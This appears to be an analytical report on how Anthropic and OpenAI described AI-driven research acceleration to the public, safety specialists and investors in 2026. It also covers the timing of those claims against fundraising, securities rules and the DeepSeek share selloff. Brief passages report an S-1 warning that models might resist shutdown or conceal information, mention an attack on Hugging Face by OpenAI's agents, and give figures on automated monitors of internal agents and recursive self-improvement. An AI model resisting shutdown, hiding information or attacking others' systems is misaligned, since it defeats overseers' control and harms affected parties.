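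Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how often people review AI-assisted code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without explicit review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the median gap between these and AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

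Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Claude now checks every proposed code change before it can be merged. Anthropic's existing checks had missed all the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. The company estimates that Claude's checks would have caught about a third of them.

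## What have Anthropic and OpenAI told different readers about the same acceleration?

Anthropic published other measures besides code share in 2026. Between June and November, it described the acceleration of its research to the public in an essay, to safety specialists in a risk report and in system cards (the safety documents released with new models), and to investors in an S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. OpenAI made its main claim in a web post in September. The table includes METR's estimate for comparison.

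| Date (2026) | Document | Main readers | Measure | Value | Who assessed or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* | Public, policymakers | Code share; code per engineer; output as staff estimate it | Over 80%; 8 times; about 4 times | Anthropic |
| August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | Public, safety specialists | Pace of research | "Not yet" twice as fast | Anthropic, reviewed by METR |
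| August | The same report, private version | METR | Pace of research | Just under 2, with more than 2 "plausible" | Anthropic, reviewed by METR |
| 6 September | OpenAI's *Research acceleration* | Public | OpenAI's definition of an automated research intern | Reached | OpenAI |
| 17 September | Anthropic's automation index | Public, governments, researchers | Share of research work that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic, with AI as the rater |
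| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Customers, safety specialists | Pace of progress | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic |
| 26 October | S-1 | Investors | Threshold for dramatic acceleration | No current model designated as past it | Anthropic |
| 2 November | First amendment to the S-1 | Investors | The same threshold | "May imminently meet" it | Anthropic |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Public | Pace of progress | 1.9 times | METR, with redactions by Anthropic |
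| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Customers, safety specialists | The threshold, for this model | Not met, but uncertain | Anthropic |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the S-1 | Investors | The threshold, for the company | Met | Anthropic |

An investor who read only the last row and a customer who read only the row above it would get opposite answers to what seems to be the same question.

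### How Anthropic counted the 26%

Mint reports that Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index by using Slack messages and other records of its staff's work to rate that work on Epoch AI's scale. AI collaborated with people or led in more than 90% of the work. If Claude led 26%, then more than 64% was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

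The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but an index of this kind can jump after a small change in what Claude can do. Suppose Claude could do 70% of a certain kind of task in February and 80% in August, and the rater counts anything over 75% as "most of a task". If these tasks make up a quarter of all research, the index goes from 0 to 25%, although Claude does only a seventh more of each task than before.

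Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Errors by the AI rater may matter less than they seem. If it wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4 and demoted one in ten AL4 tasks to AL3, the true figure for August would be about 21%. But the same error rates would also have pushed February's figure above the reported 1%, unless fewer than a tenth of tasks were at AL3 then. Rating errors alone therefore probably don't explain the rise, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

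Anthropic also published figures on oversight with the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it was carried out. The monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 over the month. A second system, which reviews finished work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. An official could find it reassuring that every action was checked, but could also notice that people saw only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts.

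### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The cover also includes the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, the part of the filing written for buyers of the shares.

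In its filing, Anthropic describes AI that builds AI as a strategy, a competitive necessity and a risk. The blogger thezvi, who read the full text, summarises the core business plan as "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Zinner quotes Anthropic's warning that as Claude speeds up the company's work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes", which people might then find hard to understand or control.

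Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the founders also acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development may require slowing the pace of capability improvements, especially when AI itself is driving that pace.

Anthropic rewrote its warning about acceleration twice in 15 days. Zinner compared the three versions:

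| Filing | Could Anthropic miss an acceleration? | Has it met its threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify" one until afterwards | It has designated no current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It has "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | As on 2 November | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

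Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted from its assessment, so investors know what Anthropic concluded but can't check the forecasts behind it.

### Statements that can all be true

Most of the numbers in the first table are compatible because they measure different things. The widest gap is between 8 times the code and 1.9 times the pace. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to infer researchers' uplift from the code figure. A limiting case in the discussion of his post assumes that researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that each unit of progress needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code they produce,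 because the other work would take up all their time.

By the same reasoning, researchers could produce eight times the code only if work other than coding originally took up no more than an eighth of their time, which seems far too little. So the proportions must have changed, with much more code now written for each piece of progress. If research goes about 1.6 times as fast with AI, as roughly estimated from METR's figures earlier, each unit of progress now comes with around five times as much code. Some of the extra code may be useful work that nobody had time for before, such as the 800 fixes that Claude made to one class of errors in April, and some may be waste.

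Anthropic's essay is slightly inconsistent about the baseline for the eightfold figure, which is 2021–2025 in the introduction and 2024 in a later, more detailed passage. The two baselines differ because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, eight times the 2024 level would be only 6.7 times the 2021–2025 average. The later passage is probably accurate.

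The staff estimates of uplift are harder to reconcile with the pace of progress. They rose from about 4 times in March to about 12 times in October among users of the most capable internal model. The Indian Express reports that the October figure was double what staff had said a few months before. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take ten times the uplift it had observed, or 40 times if the observed uplift was the 4 times from the survey. Redwood Research thought an uplift of 5 times would be enough.

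If the pace of research rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, output 12 times as high would make research 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 2.9 times as fast on Redwood's. Anthropic's estimate therefore matches the 1.6 derived from METR's figures only if staff really are 12 times as productive, while Redwood's matches it if they are about 3 times as productive. The lower productivity figure is easier to believe because METR gives the polls very little weight.

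The estimates of pace differ partly because they rest on different models. According to thezvi, the estimate was at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card, about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. He grants that someone who plotted only the models Anthropic has released could argue that the trend did not change apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. Anthropic had several stronger models that outsiders could not test, so its staff and the public could honestly disagree about the same kind of chart.

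Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The difference would matter to an investor, because under the first explanation part of Anthropic's acceleration is a measurement error, while under the second its rivals are weaker than they look.

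Anthropic's and METR's accounts of what caused the acceleration also sound different but agree. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that its speedup in 2025 came from factors other than AI. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. But Anthropic added that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend, and METR thought other factors had probably influenced its start. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have set off the acceleration but cannot account for how long it has lasted.

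The opposite answers of 9 and 10 November can also both be true. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic judged one model by what it had observed, while in the amended S-1 it judged the whole company by what it expected, which its policy allows. The bigger problem is that the two answers reached different readers. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed the company's safety publications but not its SEC filings would have seen only the "not met" answer. But on 5 November, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish had said that Anthropic would publish a report on its pace and its position under the policy within weeks.

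### The August risk report

Anthropic's August risk report is the clearest case of different readers getting different impressions of the same fact. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

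METR, which had both versions, calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, which is less than 2, so the public sentence was accurate as a best guess. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

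How much the omission matters depends on the reader. Suppose Anthropic privately put the chance that it had passed 2 at 40%. An investor valuing the company would hardly care about the difference between 1.97 and 2.03. But an official who wants to act whenever the chance that a developer has passed 2 is above 10% would act if they knew the 40% estimate, and would not act on the public statement alone.

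Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that Anthropic's models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covers. The company also redacts to keep useful information from rivals, but that reason justifies removing details of a method much better than it justifies removing a sentence that admits uncertainty. A rival would have learned nothing about how to catch up from knowing that Anthropic might be slightly above 2 instead of slightly below it.

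It was also the second time in a year that METR had criticized Anthropic's public case. In May, METR found that the February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion on automated research, partly because the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate the work before fully automating it.

### Two more statements that are hard to reconcile

On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until later. A week later, it told them that this had already happened. The first statement was true, but a reader would naturally assume the problem was hypothetical.

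Anthropic may have learned something between its first filing and the correction, since METR's staff finished their eleven weeks at the company on 29 October. But it had already discussed the 2025 speedup in its August report, so it knew about at least that acceleration when it first filed. The public record doesn't show whether it also knew by then that it had recognised the acceleration late. The correction counts in the company's favour because it put the admission in a document that investors were about to rely on.

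In its June essay, Anthropic used "closing the loop" to name a possible future stage, dated "20XX?", in which AI agents build and train models themselves. It told readers that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable". According to thezvi, investors learned in October that closing the loop was the plan. Meanwhile, Amodei was proposing a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

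These positions are consistent if Anthropic wants everyone to slow down but will keep racing until they do. It expects to lose if it doesn't close the loop only because it expects its rivals to close theirs, and a law that stopped all of them would remove that danger. According to thezvi, admitting embedded evaluators is the only part of Amodei's proposals that Anthropic will carry out alone. The plan may also stop short of the full autonomy that Amodei wants to prohibit.

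Outsiders cannot tell how hard Anthropic would work for a law limiting the speed of AI development. An investor who believes the company must close the loop to survive should expect it to resist any limit that rivals might evade. An official who has heard only the call for speed limits might expect its support. Anthropic's response to a specific bill, including its means of enforcement, would show which expectation was more accurate.

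### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. By this it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

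The word "automated" suggests more independence than the results show. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks but needed help with 33 of those 60, they completed only 27 alone. Tasks of a few days presumably need at least as much help.

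This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, since an intern can need supervision. But an investor may hear that OpenAI has automated several days of a researcher's work, while a research manager at a rival, who knows how long it takes to rescue a failing experiment, will want to know how much of the researcher's time those interventions took. If the researcher spends ten minutes correcting the agent on a task that would have taken her six hours, the agent has saved nearly all of her time. If she spends three hours, it has saved half.

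In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. This is a fair challenge to anyone who takes the milestone as proof that research ability is improving rapidly. It is weaker evidence against a research speedup, because a company can get more research done by running more agents, even if their success rate stays the same. An unchanged rate on harder tasks would also be progress.

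Readers cannot rank the two companies by comparing OpenAI's figure on interventions with Anthropic's 26%. Anthropic measured the share of all its research work that AI leads, while OpenAI's figure covers only successful tasks of a certain length. A task that an OpenAI agent completes with one correction might count as AL3 or AL4 on the scale Anthropic used, depending on the size of the correction. Anthropic has suggested that other labs publish similar measurements, but they would not be fairly comparable without a common method.

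### How the audiences responded

Critics have accused Anthropic of opposite faults. In response to the June essay, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the long-standing charge of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by calling it dangerously good. When the S-1 appeared, thezvi complained that Anthropic had downplayed the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

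Both criticisms could be right, since they concern different documents. A company that wanted officials to take it seriously and investors to stay calm would write an alarming essay and a dull prospectus. But 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its models might, in some conditions, resist being shut down or conceal information. Lawyers also tend to make every prospectus dull, so the difference in tone is weak evidence that the company planned it.

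Researchers who follow AI progress reacted most strongly to METR's report, which, according to thezvi, led many of them to expect faster progress. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The reaction annoyed thezvi, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same as the report for months. But the companies risked little by making these claims, whereas METR had examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees without taking payment. Its report also contained new facts about unreleased models, so it is hard to say how much of the reaction was due to METR's independence.

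Rivals and officials mostly responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which some supported and others opposed. They said much less about the figures.

Investors' response is difficult to connect to the speedup claims. 24 Chasa, citing Reuters, reports that some current and potential investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion around the time of the S-1, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier. It links the offering to growing doubts about whether huge spending on AI will pay off, not to anything the company said about acceleration. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment to the S-1 contained both new text on AI safety and the third-quarter results, which showed an operating loss after a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million. Nobody could separate the effects of the two by watching the company's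 valuation.

Anthropic (2026) planned to list on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT, but had not set a price or a number of shares when it filed. Playtech, citing Gizmodo, gives the planned first day of trading as 19 November, nine days after Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold.

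## Are speedup claims timed to fundraising?

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, eight days after telling investors that it had met its threshold. It charged $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 it had planned, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion and that a private sale at the same price raised another $26 billion. Speedup claims and fundraising have come close together before, and some observers suspect that companies plan the timing. Economic theory gives firms a reason to speak before they raise money, but what they say may well be true.

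### Why a firm might speak before it raises money

Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, model a firm that can show how good it is only by revealing something its competitors can use. In an earlier version (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980), the firm issues new shares to pay for an innovation about which it has private information. Revealing some of that information gets the firm a better price for its shares but makes the rest less valuable.

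An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. After raising the money it needs, a developer will be worth 150 if its method for automating research is strong and 75 if it is weak. A strong method has ten steps, and a weak one has just the first four. Investors consider the two equally likely, so they value the developer at 112.5. To raise 30, it must sell 26.7% of itself, which leaves its existing owners with a stake worth 110 if the method is strong.

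A strong developer proves that its method is not weak by publishing five steps. If this helps rivals enough to lower the developer's value to 142.5, it has to sell only 21.1% of itself to raise 30, and its owners keep 112.5, more than if it had stayed silent. If the developer needed only 15, its owners would keep 127.5 after publishing and 130 after staying silent, so it would not publish. Technical disclosures should therefore appear before firms sell a large part of themselves.

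Anthropic sold a fairly small part of the company. CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) puts the number of new shares at 956 million. Together with the private sale, these shares raised about $105 billion, or 7% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. If Anthropic was worth a tenth more than investors thought, its existing owners lost about $10.5 billion by selling too cheaply. Publishing a method to correct investors' mistake would have paid only if the help to rivals cost Anthropic less than that loss, which was about 0.6% of its value. So it makes sense that the company let METR publish its pace but redacted much of the evidence about what drove it.

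A firm raising money privately may not need to publish anything, because it can show investors confidential figures. AnIntent, citing TechCrunch, reports that seven investment firms co-led Anthropic's May 2026 round, which is few enough to brief in private. Confidentiality works less well if an investor is also a rival, as Google is. Google is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Rolfes (2026) in PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*.

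### Why the date itself is informative

In the model of Guttman and colleagues, a manager may learn two facts about a firm, each early, late or never, and can prove or withhold whatever she knows. Investors cannot see when she learned a fact. If she has disclosed only one fact by the end, investors pay more for the firm if she disclosed it late than if she disclosed it early. This is surprising, because a firm that discloses promptly seems to have less to hide.

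Suppose a developer has published one figure, and investors have to guess a second, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Half of all developers never learn their second figure, a quarter learn it early and a quarter learn it late. Developers who learn that their figure is above the investors' guess publish it. The guess must therefore be 41.4, which is the average for the remaining developers, who either don't know their figure or know that it is lower than the guess.

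Now suppose the first figure came out late. A developer that knew only its second figure at the start would have published it then if it was above, say, 30. Investors can therefore rule out developers that knew their second figure early and whose figure was between 30 and the guess. Those figures are below average, so ruling them out raises the guess, but only to 41.7.

Guttman and colleagues also predict that managers who are about to issue shares will disclose early more often, because they care more about the current share price. Both theories therefore predict truthful claims before a funding round. The earlier cheap-talk example predicted false ones, because doubling the investor stakes led a low-speedup developer to exaggerate. A claim made just before a round fits all these theories, so we can't tell from its date whether it is true.

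### The calendar

The next table covers September 2025 to November 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) gives the valuations for autumn 2025, and Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* gives the dates of Anthropic's 2026 rounds. The table leaves out Anthropic's statements in its public S-1 and the amendments, because a statement in a fundraising document always coincides with fundraising.

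| Date | Funding event | Statement about speedup |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Investors value Anthropic at $183 billion | – |
| October 2025 | Investors value OpenAI at $500 billion | Amodei says AI writes 90% of code at Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia agree to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, at about $350 billion | – |
| December 2025 | – | OpenAI warns about recursive self-improvement |
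| February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion at $380 billion (12 February) | Anthropic judges that Opus 4.6 has not crossed its research threshold |
| March 2026 | OpenAI raises $122 billion at $852 billion | – |
| 28 May | Anthropic raises $65 billion at $965 billion | – |
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft S-1 | – |
| 4 June | – | Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* |
| 8 June | OpenAI submits its own confidential S-1 | – |
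| August | – | Anthropic's risk report |
| 6 September | – | OpenAI says it has an automated research intern |
| 12 September | OpenAI says it will not list in 2026 | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
| 17 September | – | Anthropic's 26% figure |
| 22 September | – | Opus 5.5 system card |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 | – |
| 9 November | – | Mythos 5.2 system card |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices its shares | – |

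The June essay attracted the most suspicion because it appeared a week after Anthropic announced a funding round and three days after it submitted the draft S-1. But it came too late to affect the price of the May round, for which Fortune (2026) describes "relentless demand". It was also too early for the public offering, which was priced 167 days later. The date depended partly on the data, because Anthropic could not have had a code share for all of May until the month ended.

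The essay still reached investors. Five days later, Rolfes cited its figures on code as the "strongest internal validation" of what Anthropic sells to businesses. He also listed five things investors still needed to know to justify the valuation, and none concerned research speed. So the essay may have helped Anthropic a little with investors, whether or not Anthropic planned the timing.

When start-ups raise money by promising self-improving AI, the claim is the sales pitch, so it coincides with fundraising by definition. Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up, is an extreme case of selling a promise. Rolfes lists it at a valuation of $32 billion with no recurring revenue, so its investors are paying for research that has not yet produced a business. The timing of such a promise is not evidence of whether it is realistic.

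### How many claims would match by chance?

If a firm raises money every 120 days, and any claim within 30 days before or after a round counts as a match, the windows cover 60 of every 120 days. On average, half of the firm's claims would then match even if it chose their dates at random. If it made eight independent claims, at least six would match about 14% of the time. Claims meant to promote a round would have to come before it, and counting only those in the 30 days before a round lowers the chance of a random match to 25%.

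The same method works for Anthropic in 2026, when its funding events were the February and May rounds, the two S-1 dates and the pricing of its shares. Windows of 30 days around them cover 180 of the 322 days from 1 January to 18 November, or 56%. Three of the seven Anthropic statements in the table for 2026 fall inside a window, compared with about four expected if the dates were random.

Widening the windows to 45 days adds all three September statements, so six of the seven match. This is weak evidence of planning, because the wider windows cover 78% of the year and random dates would produce five or six matches. A critic and a defender of Anthropic could each choose a window that suited their case.

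More data would help, but collecting enough may take many years. If a company timed its claims so that 75% fell near a funding round instead of 50%, a researcher would need about 30 independent claims to have a good chance of detecting it. The three September statements are not really independent, because they came within 11 days of each other and probably shared some causes.

Companies negotiate with investors before they announce a round, so a claim that appears far from any announcement may still have been aimed at investors. OpenAI's September claim came 90 days after its confidential filing, but that gap does not rule out talks with investors at the time.

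Tech Trenches compares the timing of Anthropic's valuations and its changing safety promises and finds a sequence, but admits that outsiders can't tell whether one caused the other. The same caution applies to the dates of speedup claims.

### Other reasons for the dates

A new model can prompt both a speedup claim and a funding round. The developer publishes a system card, often with a speedup estimate, and strong sales of the model attract investors. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, growth that would be reason enough for a large round.

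Suppose a firm releases a model every 60 days, makes a speedup claim within 14 days after each release, and closes a funding round 14 days after every second release, without timing any claim to a round. Half of its claims would still fall within 14 days of a round, more than twice the 23% expected for random dates.

Funding can also cause the speedup. A developer that has just raised $65 billion can buy more computing power and run more AI agents, so it may have a larger speedup to report.

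Policy explains other dates. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August because of its own reporting schedule. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Jack Clark says the company wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they started hearing about it in earnest. His explanation is plausible, but he would have had reason to give it even if the company had investors in mind.

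Amodei's essay of 12 September is harder to explain as promotion. He said his concern came partly from AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and partly from recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports speculation that Anthropic's banks might lower the valuation or postpone the offering as a result. Anthropic also warned in its S-1 that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

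By then Anthropic already had a costly dispute with Washington. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 while the company was preparing its offering. A firm that cared only about its share price would probably have avoided another argument until after the offering. Some investors may still have admired its candour, and one investor, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, publicly insisted that the offering would go ahead.

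### What the law lets a company say before an offering

US securities law discourages companies from timing speedup claims to fundraising, as critics suspect they do. Offering shares before filing a registration statement, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", violates Section 5(c) of the Securities Act. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the SEC and the courts interpret "offer" broadly, to include any communication meant to stimulate interest in the company or its planned sale. An essay about how fast a company's research is moving could count as an offer, depending on its purpose.

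A company that wants to keep talking can use several exemptions. Rule 135 allows a brief notice that an offering is planned, and Anthropic (2026) cited it when announcing its confidential submission on 1 June. Rule 163A protects statements made more than 30 days before filing if they don't mention the offering (LegalFix, *§ 230.163A*). Statements made within those 30 days lose this protection but aren't automatically illegal. The company must then rely on another exemption or argue that it made no offer.

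According to *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, on the personal-finance blog Financial Samurai, a confidential submission does not count as a filing. Anthropic's 30-day period under Rule 163A therefore started on 26 September, a month before its public S-1. The company's three September statements came 34 to 44 days before that filing, just early enough for the rule. The table shows no others until after the filing. This would be expected if lawyers had told the company to stop, but it was also silent in July, when no filing was near.

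A search for promotion in the 30 days before a public filing therefore covers the period when the law most discourages it. Claims might cluster just before that window, either because the company rushed them out or because it cancelled later ones. But Anthropic may not have known its filing date in advance. At the end of August, Financial Samurai expected the filing soon after 7 September and thought Anthropic had already lost the protection of Rule 163A.

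Restrictions continue after the public filing. The Information notes that managers generally avoid interviews from the filing until the registration takes effect. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public in 2004, Google's lawyers and bankers panicked, even though the founders had given the interview months earlier. An interview's publication date can therefore differ widely from the date when the company chose to speak.

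Companies can still talk privately to large investors to find out whether they would buy, which the SEC calls "testing the waters", so the rules limit public promotion more than private persuasion. Reuters reporters Saini and Wang write that the drop in Anthropic's valuation just before the public S-1 followed an investor event where the company disclosed some financial details. Anyone studying only public claims would miss such conversations.

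The rules also make silence before an offering harder to interpret, since a firm's lawyers may have insisted on it. In Guttman and colleagues' model, by contrast, investors should be more suspicious of a silent firm if it is about to issue shares, because such a firm is keen to publish good news.

The SEC may soon loosen these limits. In May 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would welcome changes to the gun-jumping rules, which have not been updated in more than 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). He invited comments until 27 July, according to Free Writings (2026). If the SEC relaxes the rules and speedup claims then rise shortly before offerings, that would be better evidence of promotional timing than anything in the present calendar.

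### What a proper test would compare

Before looking at any dates, a researcher would need to decide what counts as a speedup claim and how soon before a fundraising round it must appear to count as close. She could then compare how often each company makes claims in the weeks before it raises money with how often it makes them in other weeks that are equally far from a model release. Checking rivals that were not raising money at the time would show whether the whole industry was making more claims for some other reason.

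Even a clear rise in speedup claims before funding rounds would be as consistent with Bhattacharya and Ritter's honest firm as with a boastful one. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to check how accurate the claims were. If figures published before a round turned out to be too high more often than figures published at other times, that would suggest hype. If they were equally accurate, the company would only have timed honest claims to suit the round. Dated internal drafts would also help, especially if they showed that a company had held a finished report until just before a round opened.

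Anthropic's listing may make such a test easier, because the company will now report results every quarter, on dates it announces in advance. If speedup claims appeared just before a planned share sale but not before ordinary quarterly results, their timing would be hard to explain by the reporting calendar alone.

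## Why did the same AI efficiency news sink some shares and lift others?

The largest share-price reaction to news of AI efficiency followed a claim by DeepSeek, an unlisted affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, which released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Apple and Meta rose that day. Investors in all three companies had heard the same news, that a Chinese lab had apparently come close to the best American models for a few million dollars.

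### What the $5.6 million covered

The $5.576 million figure that alarmed investors was the estimated cost of training V3, not R1, which DeepSeek later developed from it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in December, bases the estimate on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for the full training run, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

DeepSeek said this figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments" (ablation experiments test what each part of a design contributes). It also excluded salaries, because it covered only chip rental. If DeepSeek spent five hours of chip time on experiments for every hour on the final run, chip rental alone would have cost $33 million. Investors had no figure for the extra training that turned V3 into R1. An account published that September put the computing cost of the reinforcement-learning stage of that training at about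 $294,000 (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

How cheap V3 looked depended on what it was compared with. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a similar model, took 30.84 million hours on better chips (*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025)), about 11 times as much chip time as V3. Stanford's AI Index estimated that Llama's training cost $170 million, or 30 times as much as V3's. Two days before the selloff, The Wall Street Journal compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the $100 million to $1 billion that Dario Amodei had given as the cost of building a model. That made V3 look 18 to 180 times cheaper, but the Journal may have compared the cost of one run with that of a whole project.

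Some analysts doubted DeepSeek's self-reported hours. But *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and estimated about 2.5 million hours, close to DeepSeek's number. The claim was therefore plausible for what it covered, and the problems came mostly from readers who thought it covered more.

### Why the market moved a week late

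The V3 report had been public for a month by 27 January, and R1 for a week. Sherwood News' *A quick and dirty timeline of the market's DeepSeekFreak* (2025) shows how the news spread. Dow Jones mentioned R1 on 22 January, in a story mainly about another Chinese company. *Nature* reported scientists' enthusiasm on the 23rd, and The Wall Street Journal published the cost comparison on the 25th. By the 26th, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

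The cost figure also mattered more after R1 appeared, because R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model. The low cost of a model some way behind the best ones is weak evidence of what the best ones need to cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $60 for o1-preview.

The newsletter Understanding AI doubts that DeepSeek caused the crash. It suggests that traders had already learned of President Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which he announced later that day, but concedes that it can't prove this. The theory would explain the delay between DeepSeek's release and the crash, and why Nvidia did not fall again after the announcement. It fits other shares less well, since Apple rose 3.3% despite depending on Taiwanese chips, and some power producers fell further than Nvidia.

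### Who lost and who gained

The table combines closing prices from Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025), Benzinga's *7 AI Infrastructure Stocks Plunge Over 20%, Outpace Semiconductor Rout* (2025), and Taboga.

| What the companies do | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Design AI chips | Nvidia −17.0% |
| Equip data centres | Vertiv −29.9%, Arista −22.4% |
| Generate power or make power equipment | Vistra −28.3%, GE Vernova −21.5%, Constellation −20.8% |
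| Build AI models and data centres | Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9% |
| Sell devices that run AI | Apple +3.3% |

Shares in the business software companies Salesforce and ServiceNow were up 2.6% and 2.3% during trading. *Salesforce stock gains as AI services drive optimism* (2025) attributes the gains to a note in which the bank Barclays argued that firms selling AI assistants would benefit from cheaper models.

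Suppliers of power and equipment had the most to lose because their share prices already assumed a boom. Vistra's shares had risen 257% in 2024. According to Utility Dive, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said AI accounted for about 75% of US electricity demand in most long-range forecasts, though they presumably meant 75% of the growth in demand.

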